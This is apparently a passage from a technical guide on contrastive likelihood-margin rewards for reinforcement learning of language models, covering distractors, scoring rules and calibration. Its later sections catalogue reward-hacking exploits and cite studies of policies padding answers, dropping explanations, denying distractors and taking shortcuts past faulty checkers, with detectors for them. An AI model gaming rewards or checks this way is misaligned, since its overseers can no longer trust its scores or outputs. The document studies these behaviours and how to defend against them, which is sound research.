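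This applies to rewards trained on distractors, such as reward models, step graders and fine-tuned judges. A likelihood margin from a frozen model involves no such training. If an odd phrase makes a distractor less likely by the same amount for every response in a group, GRPO cancels the effect when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

When Li and colleagues used human captions as positives and the policy's captions as negatives, the reward model scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50%. Small edits leave smaller differences between positives and negatives, but those can matter too. About a third of their edited captions were about 5% shorter than the originals. On a length-sensitive benchmark category, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion version scored 18.7%, because they had learned to use length in opposite directions.

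Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of shortcut while training a retrieval model. For each query, they mixed three distractors generated by a language model with fifteen real passages. The model soon learned to recognise the generated distractors, and their weight in the loss fell by a factor of more than 1,000. The updates they still produced increasingly trained the model to detect where a passage came from. The table shows ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four datasets.

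| Distractors | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Real passages only | 64.7 |
| Written by a model, without a list of requirements | 1.7 |
| Written by a model, breaking listed requirements | 11.5 |
| Real passages and the first written kind | 63.1 |
| Real passages and the second written kind, with a penalty | 66.6 |

The second kind also imitated the style of real passages, and the penalty kept the written distractors from clustering at recognisable similarity scores. On one dataset, the better distractors added 0.9 points without the penalty and 2.3 with it. Even these distractors failed badly when used alone, so real errors should stay in the mixture. These results are for retrieval, and a reward model may be more or less sensitive, but any model that trains on both kinds of text could learn the shortcut.

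### Checking a distractor, in order

The equivalence test comes first. A judge should read the question, the reference and the distractor, then decide whether the distractor means the same as the reference and whether it would also be a correct answer. The second question catches distractors that are correct but differ in meaning from the reference. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) uses a separate validity check of this kind, and *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) uses a language model to relabel wrongly rejected passages.

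Testing for equivalence before attractiveness matters most when the procedure keeps only the most attractive candidate, because a synonym of the correct answer would displace a good distractor. Suppose 10 of 200 candidates are correct by accident. If 9 of those 10 and 38 of the 190 wrong ones pass the attractiveness test, 19% of the candidates that pass are correct answers mislabelled as wrong. An equivalence test that first removes 8 of the 10 cuts this to about 5%.

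No judge will catch every distractor that is actually correct, since even people sometimes disagree. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of public health questions, lists multiple correct answers as a type of error. Two experts who reviewed 150 of its questions agreed on 81% of them, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.39. Dropping a distractor is safer when reviewers can't agree on it.

The next step is to measure how attractive the distractor is to the current policy. The simplest way is to count how often the policy gives it as an answer. A likelihood margin tests this more directly, using completions that a checker has already marked right or wrong. Wrong completions should have margins near or below zero, and right ones should have clearly positive margins. If the wrong completions also have margins well above zero, the distractor is probably too easy. If the right ones have margins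 near zero, the distractor may be a synonym of the reference that the first test missed. The collapse at the highest overlap in the zoom curriculum suggests that the most extreme distractors aren't always best.

The third check is for length and style, and it matters most if a reward model will train on the pairs. Comparing averages can reveal obvious problems. In Plan-RewardBench's safety tasks, the worse trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, including the tool descriptions they share, so a judge that prefers short trajectories might do well there without understanding safety. A stronger test is to train a simple classifier on style features alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that no such classifier exceeded 65% accuracy on its pairs, which still leaves some usable signal. It also paraphrases the responses to see whether reward models keep their preferences.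 If a classifier does much better than chance, the designer can have one model rewrite both the references and the distractors so that style no longer separates them.

Finally, the distractors need refreshing as the policy improves. If the policy has stopped confusing thiamine with riboflavin, that distractor no longer separates its completions well, and the designer should sample new errors. Each new set needs its own equivalence test, because a stronger policy's "errors" are more likely to be right answers that the checker missed. The designer should replace distractors between updates, so that all completions in a GRPO group are scored against the same ones. Margins from before and after a refresh aren't comparable, so tracking progress also requires a fixed set of prompts and distractors.

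## Reading the score as confidence

Suppose that, after reading a completion, a model gives thiamine a probability of 0.4, riboflavin 0.1 and all other answers together 0.5. The margin between the two vitamins is ln(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

Someone who reads this as confidence will conclude the model is 80% sure of thiamine, but the model gives thiamine less than a 50% chance of being right. The 0.8 is the probability of thiamine assuming the answer is one of the two candidates. That assumption holds in training, where the designer supplies the right answer, but not when a user asks a question nobody has answered yet.

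The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.04 and 0.01 also give 80%, even though the model puts 95% of its probability on other answers. If the model gives thiamine a probability of 0.4 and the wrong alternative is granite, at 0.0001, the score rises to 99.98%. Adding more distractors brings the score closer to the model's actual confidence only if together they cover nearly all the plausible answers. Scores based on length-normalised likelihoods or judges' grades can't be read even as the model's probability for the correct answer when the choice is limited to the answers being compared.

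This matters to anyone who uses the score to decide whether to trust an answer, but not to a designer who only ranks completions. It also matters in training, because the reward shapes the policy's final probabilities.

### Which rewards favour an honest probability

A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when a model reports its true belief. To check whether a margin is one, take two options, thiamine and riboflavin. The model believes with probability p that thiamine is right, and reports q. The raw log-difference pays log(q / (1 − q)) if thiamine is right and the negative of that if riboflavin is, so the expected reward is

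p × log(q / (1 − q)) − (1 − p) × log(q / (1 − q)) = (2p − 1) × log(q / (1 − q))

For any p above one half, the first factor is positive, so the reward keeps growing as q approaches 1. The model therefore reports near certainty whether its belief is 0.51 or 0.99.

The log-probability of the right option within the pair, which is the log-sigmoid form of the margin, has the expected value

p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

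The slope of the expected reward, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so this reward is proper. The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), negated here to make it a reward. The table gives the expected rewards for a belief of 0.6.

| Reported probability | Raw log-difference | Log-probability of the right option | Brier reward |
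|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | −0.67 | −0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | −1.85 | −0.39 |

The plain probability of the right answer has the same flaw as the raw difference, because its expected value, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is also highest at q = 1 whenever p is above one half. The log-probability of the reference alone is proper over the whole set of answers, so a model with beliefs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 gets its best expected score by reporting exactly those probabilities. Subtracting the distractor's log-likelihood makes the score improper. Applying the log-sigmoid to the difference makes it proper again, but only for the relative probabilities of the reference and the distractor.

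Even with a frozen scorer, the policy can write text that pushes q towards certainty, and the raw margin pays for that text.

### How the choice of distractor enters the confidence

Even a proper score teaches the probability of being right among the pairs that the designer creates. Let p_i be the probability that answer i is right, and d(j|i) the probability that the procedure picks j as the distractor when i is right. The pair of i and j arises in two ways, with probabilities p_i d(j|i) and p_j d(i|j). A scorer that sees the pair without labels therefore does best to report, for answer i,

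p_i d(j|i) / (p_i d(j|i) + p_j d(i|j))

The table applies this to the opening example. In its last row, niacin accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 probability on other answers and is the most probable wrong answer.

| How the procedure picks distractors | Chance of picking riboflavin when thiamine is right | Chance of picking thiamine when riboflavin is right | Best report for thiamine |
|---|---|---|---|
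| Every wrong answer equally often | Same | Same | 0.80 |
| In proportion to the model's beliefs | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Always the most probable wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, the two vitamins are paired only when riboflavin is correct, so the pairing reveals the answer. Edit traces can reveal it in a similar way. If a certain wording never occurs in a reference, then when one answer contains it, the best report for the other is 1.

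Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, derived this formula for statistical models that learn to tell real data from noise generated from that data. The formula suggests two remedies. The designer can make the procedure symmetric, so that d(j|i) equals d(i|j) and the two terms cancel, or add log(d(j|i) / d(i|j)) to the margin during training, so that the underlying scores recover the log-probabilities up to a constant. The second requires knowing d, which is hard when a language model writes the distractors on request.

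The models learned little from noise that was easy to recognise. On data close to a ring, noise generated near the data gave about a tenth of the error of standard noise, but standard noise did better on simple bell-shaped data.

A further problem with preference pairs is that both candidates may be wrong. If the correct answer is thiamine and a judge has to choose between riboflavin and granite, riboflavin wins, and it can keep winning such comparisons without ever being correct. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measured the effect on a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They knew the true probabilities of the twelve possible outcomes because they had run all 80 combinations of the hidden conditions for each situation. The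 model was accurate at the start, and they then trained it on the verdicts of a truthful judge, which picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

With the Bradley–Terry loss, 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability moved to outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced. Shi and colleagues had predicted this result by calculating the loss's optimum before training, so more comparisons would not have helped. Training on the same comparisons with a likelihood that accounted for the judge's rule misplaced at most 1.4 points. The experiment covered one task and one model, but the optimum depends only on the true probabilities, the judge and how the procedure draws candidates.

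### Training with and without a scoring rule

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no credit for expressing doubt. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained their Qwen model on DeepScaleR, a harder set of mathematics problems than MATH, this reward raised accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%. It also raised the perplexity of the right answers from 13.1 to 34.9, so the model was right more often but put much less probability on the right answer when it was wrong. The log-probability reward gave almost the same accuracy, 37.9%, with a perplexity of 1.8. Plain probability gave 38.7% accuracy with a perplexity of 15.3, as expected from a reward that isn't a proper scoring rule. However, perplexity reflects both accuracy and calibration, and the right-or-wrong reward lowered it in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

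Newer methods have the policy state a confidence after its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR):

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the policy reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Answers that are more likely to be right therefore earn more, so the policy can't raise its expected reward by answering badly to make its accuracy easier to predict.

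The RLCR experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on questions that require two paragraphs of evidence, with one or both paragraphs removed from two thirds of the prompts. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other datasets, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after RLCR.

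Damani and colleagues also estimated confidence from the average probability of the answer's tokens in the correctness-trained policy, with an error of 0.36. The policy usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so the tokens that repeat that answer are nearly certain. A likelihood margin taken at the same point has the same problem, because after "so it must be thiamine", riboflavin is improbable whether or not the reasoning was sound.

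The reward needs a correctness term. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the log or Brier score alone, and accuracy fell to almost zero. A policy can get the highest possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated. Adding a correctness reward of 1 to the log score isn't enough to prevent this. An answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

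The next table shows what this did to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions, accuracy (%) | Hard questions, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and the Brier score | 63.2 | 20.3 |

With the failing rewards, the policy sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Giving the log score a weight of about 0.19 did not reduce accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues also did not divide by the group's standard deviation, which is a sensible precaution because a scoring rule's guarantees apply to the reward before any rescaling.

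Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared several of these methods after training on mathematics. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy (%) | Mathematics, ECE | Other subjects, accuracy (%) | Other subjects, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 0.42 | 51.4 | 0.34 |
| Correctness | 66.6 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.48 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 66.0 | 0.17 | 51.4 | 0.31 |
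| RLCR | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 |

Behavioral Calibration combines confidence statements made throughout the reasoning. RL-ARC has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises the gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

These penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.40. Models trained on correctness tend to be overconfident, so lowering their stated confidence may be part of why the method works, but it could make an already cautious model underconfident.

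The loss of accuracy also varies more than it appears to in the table. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy in mathematics was 59.5% with the correctness reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

None of the rewards in this comparison, or in the two studies before it, uses a distractor. The results show that a right-or-wrong reward often damages calibration and that a scoring rule can repair much of the damage, but nobody has run the same comparison with a margin as the reward. A designer who wants both the contrast and calibrated confidence could use the contrast to grade the reasoning and score the stated confidence separately, with a correctness reward at least as large as the weight on the Brier term.

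### Distractors that correct a stated confidence

Wrong answers have proved useful for calibration after training. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model asked about an unfamiliar subject tends to accept whatever the question suggests. It might give 60% confidence to a person's birth in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model write several rival answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and computes

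corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / (total confidence in all the answers, or 1 if the total is smaller)

If a model assigns 0.9 to thiamine, 0.6 to riboflavin and 0.3 to niacin, the total is 1.8 and the corrected confidence in thiamine is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. In the opening example, thiamine and riboflavin add up to only 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 would inflate thiamine's 0.4 to 0.8, but the total has a lower limit of 1, so thiamine stays at 0.4.

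Synonyms would be counted as separate answers, so adding "vitamin B1" at 0.9 would raise the total to 2.7 and cut the confidence in thiamine to 0.33. To prevent this, a small model that detects entailment and contradiction reduces the weight of overlapping answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dividing by the total with this adjustment lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171. Dividing without the adjustment raised the error from 0.240 to 0.358.

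DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree, which lowered the error to 0.097. For GPT-4.1 on the harder SimpleQA, the errors were 0.547 as stated, 0.164 after division and 0.089 after averaging. Averaging doesn't always help, since division alone did best on Qwen3-1.7B (0.084 against 0.177). DINCO trains no policy, so its results don't show how a policy would respond to being rewarded for the corrected confidence. *CaliDist* (2026) instead puts distractors in the prompt to test how stable the model's confidence is.

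### Reward models and judges on hard pairs

A reward model assigns a probability to each pair, and that probability can be badly wrong when the two answers are close. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on RewardBench. The log loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of the correct choice. A model that assigned 50% to every pair would have a log loss of 0.693.

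| Type of pair | Accuracy (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 0.179 |
| Reasoning | 94.0 | 0.382 |
| Safety | 75.3 | 0.519 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 48.8 | 1.040 |

On the hard pairs, the reward model was no more accurate than chance, but its scores were overconfident. Its loss equals that of a model that assigns 85% confidence to its choice on every pair and is right half the time. Methods designed to express uncertainty hardly helped. An ensemble of five reward models had a loss of 1.027, and the paper's own method had a loss of 1.020. The distractor here is the rejected response, and the overconfidence appears on the kind of pairs a designer would choose as hard negatives.

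A dataset that records only the winner of each comparison gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, blame the Bradley–Terry loss for this and recommend the Brier score. But the log loss is also proper and works just as well with a label of 0.51, while training with the Brier score on recorded winners would still use only ones and zeros. Keeping the annotators' confidence seems more important than the choice between the two scores.

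Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy, so an accuracy benchmark can't replace a calibration test. For uses such as blocking unsafe answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate step that converts reward scores into probabilities.

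There is less evidence on judges. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) comes closest to training a judge with a proper score over right and wrong options. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model assigns a probability to each listed option and is trained on the sum of the log and Brier scores. When a passage lacks the evidence for an answer, the training target is an equal probability for every option. The model runs its input through the same layers up to eight times to improve its answers. Going from three passes to eight raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.0%, but it also raised calibration error from 0.082 to 0.093, because confidence kept growing after most answers had settled. When the model was used as the only reward for training another model, the second model's share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. Gan and colleagues don't report calibration error separately for close pairs.

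### Testing the calibration of a contrastive score

The test needs questions that neither the policy nor the scorer has trained on. For each question, the designer shows the scorer the reference and a distractor in random order, then records the probability of the answer it favours and whether that answer is the reference. Always recording the reference's probability would spoil the test, because the reference is always right. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the corresponding calculation of expected calibration error (ECE) for reward models.

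With 100 pairs in each confidence group, even a perfectly calibrated scorer would show a calibration error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance. A useless score can also have a low error. For example, a scorer that gives every pair 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of zero. The log or Brier score should therefore be reported alongside the calibration error.

Results for random and hard distractors should be reported separately. Suppose the scorer reports 80% confidence on every pair, and is right on 98% of the random ones and 62% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the measured calibration error is zero, even though the scorer is too cautious on the random pairs and badly overconfident on the hard ones. Thies and colleagues prove that, for rankings, good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on larger sets, so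 a score meant for sets of four answers should be tested on sets of four.

The next set of questions leaves out the right answer. For a question about beriberi, the options might be only riboflavin and niacin, and their probabilities must still add up to 1. A scorer that gives riboflavin 90% here is unsafe to use on open questions, however good its results on ordinary pairs. For questions with missing evidence, Gan and colleagues require the top probability to stay below the midpoint between an equal share and certainty, which is 0.75 for two options and 0.625 for four. The same limit would work here. A better design adds the option "neither". The probability given to "neither" should match how often the right answer is missing, so the test should include such sets about as often as they will occur in use.

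Removing evidence from the prompt, as Damani and colleagues did, is a different test, because the right answer still exists and the policy's confidence in it should only be lower. This test suits the policy's stated confidence, which the designer should measure before and after training, on unfamiliar subjects as well as the training task. The designer has to repeat the tests on pairs whenever the source of distractors changes, because a new d(j|i) changes what a well-trained scorer should output.

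## Ways to earn the reward without a better answer, and tests for them

A calibration test uses completions that the policy already writes. Training changes those completions, and any text that scores well without being a better answer becomes more common. The table lists six exploits that follow from the form of a contrastive reward. Some have appeared in training runs, and the rest are predictions from the formulas.

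| Exploit | Status | Sign in the training logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the fit to the distractor ever lower | Seen with swapped contexts, predicted for swapped answers | Fit to the distractor falls while fit to the reference stays flat | Log-sigmoid, plus a term for the reference |
| Deny likely wrong answers | Predicted | More answers named and rejected, fewer final answers | Require a final answer that matches the reference |
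| State the answer early | Seen with right-or-wrong rewards | High confidence from the first lines, or shrinking reasoning | Score only the text before the answer |
| Gain through length | Seen, also with contrastive rewards | Length rises and accuracy doesn't | Correct for length, penalise filler |
| Use a cue that marks the distractor | Seen with swapped contexts, predicted for swapped answers | Margin rises on the training distractors only | Give references and distractors the same form |
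| Change the scorer instead of the answer | Signs of it in CTRL-RAG | Old completions score higher at later checkpoints | Score with a separate, frozen model |

### Lowering or denying the distractor

If a completion leaves the probability of thiamine at 0.05 but cuts that of riboflavin from 0.04 to 0.0004, the margin rises from 0.22 to 4.83. That is a larger reward than the polished-rice explanation received, even though the right answer is no more likely than before. The CTRL-RAG runs drifted in the same way, though their reward contrasted documents rather than answers.

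The log-sigmoid limits what a policy can gain this way, but it gives the same reward for raising the fit to the reference as for lowering the fit to the distractor by the same amount. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* derives a similar balance for ConSPO, where the total push on the wrong completions equals the total push on the right ones, and both shrink as the right completions outscore the wrong ones. So the log-sigmoid stops the policy from pushing the distractor's fit ever lower, but it doesn't make thiamine any likelier. Adding a separate term for the log-fit to the reference fixes that, but it again gives vague completions some credit.

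The easiest way to lower the distractor's score is to deny it, for example by writing "Beriberi does not come from a lack of riboflavin." The policy can't see the distractor, but it can learn which wrong answers tend to be used as distractors, especially if they are its own frequent errors. Denial has some value, since ruling out every other vitamin would leave thiamine, but the margin rewards it too much, because ruling out one wrong answer can earn as much as finding the right one. A correctness gate like CTRL-RAG's would remove the reward for a completion that never gives the answer.

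### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Reasoning that follows a stated answer can hardly change the margin. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to take such shortcuts. They ran GRPO either on mathematics problems whose question number was secretly the right answer, or with a checker that also accepted any multiple of 5. They counted a completion as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the question number or the faulty checker.

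Their detector, ConfLens, stops the reasoning after each step and measures how concentrated the model's probability is on a few possible answers. Plotted across steps, these measurements form a curve, and the area under it is large when the model settles early. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector ranked a randomly chosen shortcut completion above a randomly chosen honest one 87% of the time with the hidden hints and 90% with the faulty checker. On code problems, the figure was 77% in both cases.

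A variant that tracked the likelihood of the reference did even better with the hidden hints (95%) but reached only 10% with the faulty checker, where the policy was settling on wrong answers. A monitor should therefore track the answer the policy is about to give, whether or not it is the reference. On easy questions, such as what causes beriberi, a policy that knows the answer will also be confident from the first line, so a high curve is a reason to read the completion but not proof of a shortcut.

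A model may stop explaining its reasoning if the reward doesn't depend on the explanation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward checked only the final label. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model learned to predict which of two research ideas was better. Late in training, its outputs grew longer and its reward dropped. Then the outputs fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. The recovered reward suggests that the predictions were about as good as before and that the model had lost only the explanation, which the reward didn't score.

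With a likelihood margin, a designer can choose to score only the text before the answer. A completion that answers in its first line then has nothing to score and earns no more than an empty one. Honest reasoning often names several candidates before choosing, so the scored text must end where the policy commits to an answer rather than where it first mentions one. Finding that point may require a judge.

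### Length, cues and the scorer

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models that grade reasoning steps tend to give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. Rewarding length directly causes worse problems. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, some completions were padded with blank lines or repetition, and training could collapse permanently. *Chart-RVR* addressed this by giving half the reward from 100 tokens, the full reward only above a higher threshold, and no reward for text with more than five line breaks in a row.

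Corrections for length can be exploited too. *NOVER* (2025) rewards reasoning that gives the reference a low perplexity. It divides the reference's average negative log-likelihood by 1 + ln(number of reasoning tokens) before taking the exponential. If that average is 2, the perplexity is 1.43 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.29 after 1,000, although the fit hasn't changed. To discourage this, NOVER adds a second reward for completions that beat others in the group on both perplexity and brevity. CTRL-RAG's square root leaves a similar incentive to write more.

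A cue works through a feature that references have and distractors lack. Suppose the references are chemical names and the distractors have the form "vitamin B2". A completion that ends "and its chemical name is" then favours the reference on every question, without using any knowledge of beriberi. Traces left by editing can also distinguish references from distractors, as can the round coordinates that Helm and Gurevych found in their zoom experiments.

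When the policy also supplies the likelihoods, each update can change the score of an unchanged text. NOVER updates its scorer anyway because the policy can drift away from a frozen one. Every 100 steps, it replaces 10% of the scorer with the current policy, so about 0.5% of the original scorer is left after 5,000 steps. Designers who update the scorer this way should keep a frozen copy for monitoring. Scoring the same stored completions at every checkpoint shows how much of a rising margin comes from changes in the scorer.

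### Confidence rewards and trivial text

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tested a reward with no reference and no distractor. They fine-tuned a specialist model on good writing, froze it, and rewarded a policy for text to which the specialist assigned high probability. The policy's output became less varied and relied more on stock phrases, which they call triviality bias. The reward formula causes this because, at any point in a text, always writing the most probable next token maximizes the expected log-probability.

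Their correction, TCER, uses a second frozen model, the same one before fine-tuning:

token reward = log s + 3 × (1 − s)² × log(s / b)

Here s is the token's probability under the specialist and b is its probability under the earlier model. A routine token with s = 0.9 and b = 0.8 scores −0.10, almost the same as without the correction. For a token characteristic of good writing, with s = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the correction raises the score from −1.20 to +1.43.

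The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged here over nine writing scores that language models assigned.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.3 |
| Plus confidence reward | 74.2 |
| Plus TCER | 75.9 |
| TCER without the factor (1 − s)² | 72.3 |
| TCER without log s | 68.3 |

The confidence reward helped on average despite the drift. With TCER, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell more slowly but kept falling. This is expected, because the argument about the most probable token also applies to TCER. Both scorers are frozen, so at each point some token has the highest reward, and the best policy always writes it. The correction changes which token that is. The same argument applies to a contrastive reward computed token by token with a frozen scorer.

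The variant in the last row is the closest to a pure contrast, since it rewards only the weighted log-ratio. It scored 4 points below the model that had no reinforcement learning. TCER compares two models on one text, while a contrastive reward compares two answers under one model, so this result doesn't show that a raw margin would fail in the same way, but it is still a reason to keep a term for absolute fit.

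TCER also adds 0.00001 to both probabilities before dividing, which keeps the log-ratio below about 11.5. A margin could do the same with a larger constant. With a constant of 0.01, lowering riboflavin's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would add 0.7 to the polished-rice completion's margin, instead of the 4.6 it adds with no constant.

### Weak tests for code

Two studies from 2026, neither using a contrastive reward, measured what policies learn from a check that accepts too many answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, chose the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. One set of policies earned its reward by passing the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The other set had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. Everything else was the same: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 250 tasks, 400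 steps of GRPO and five seeds per set.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests. On held-out tasks, the policies trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were wrong (interval 36 to 61%). Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

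The policies did not appear to learn to exploit the weak tests. The proportion of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, although the paper also gives an overall figure of 8.8%. Among programs that the weak tests accepted, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models for 9 of 11 persistent errors. Twelve further 800-step runs with two other models also showed no increase, though for one of those models the test could easily have missed a small one.

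Before training, Zhang ran a check that took little compute. He sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the errors that training later rewarded. A designer can check distractors the same way, because a mislabelled distractor also repeats its error every time its prompt is used.

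The finding that errors didn't grow is less likely to hold for contrastive rewards. A test suite gives the same reward to a right program and a wrong one that passes, so when a group contains both, the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. A margin is graded, so it can score a denial above a right answer. When it does, every update that samples both moves the policy towards the denial.

### An exact check beside seven faulty ones

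*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute an explanation's true quality. An access-control system allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards explanations that cite the features that matter and no others.

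They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each of seven faulty checks, while the exact check scored every completion in the background. Before training, they also measured each check's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two test explanations higher. The starting model scored 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training | Features cited, start → end |
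|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Are the features that matter cited? | 0.193 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.453 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Exact, for a rule set with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
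| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The second and third checks ignore surplus features, and the policy learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, the score from the faulty check was 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score had dropped to 0.667. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a word count would not have revealed the surplus features. When only the decision was checked, the completions within nearly every group soon had identical rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

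Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that checks that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage as checks that score too low, after adjusting for how often each run produced an update. Without that adjustment, the losses in their table from padding and from random noise are about equal. When they repeated the work with new training code, the losses were 0.02 to 0.07 with random noise and about 0.08 with the padding check, which supports the ordering. The size of the damage did not replicate. The padding check's losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 across ten repeat runs, compared with about 0.22 originally.

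A likelihood margin resembles the check for whether the features are enough. It measures whether a text suffices to pick thiamine over riboflavin, and it doesn't penalize extra or false claims. Padding a completion with every known fact about thiamine is therefore a likely exploit, though these runs didn't test it. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards. Here, that could be the share of a completion's claims that a judge finds both true and relevant to the answer. The halt in updates is less likely with a margin, because eight completions seldom get exactly the same score. If the margin saturated, GRPO would keep training the model, mostly on noise.

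### A test to run before training

The designer writes seven completions for a sample of prompts and scores them before training. The table's probabilities for beriberi are illustrative. The last score column is the sum of the log-sigmoid and the log-fit to the reference.

| Completion | "Thiamine" | "Riboflavin" | Margin | Log-sigmoid | With reference term | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
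| Empty | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.59 | −3.58 | The baseline |
| On topic but vague | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.56 | −1.48 | Close to the baseline |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 | −0.01 | −0.12 | The highest score |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | −2.08 | −4.38 | Below the baseline |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.86 | −0.02 | −0.07 | Well below "right" |
| Denial: "a B vitamin, but not riboflavin" | 0.50 | 0.005 | 4.61 | −0.01 | −0.70 | Well below "right" |
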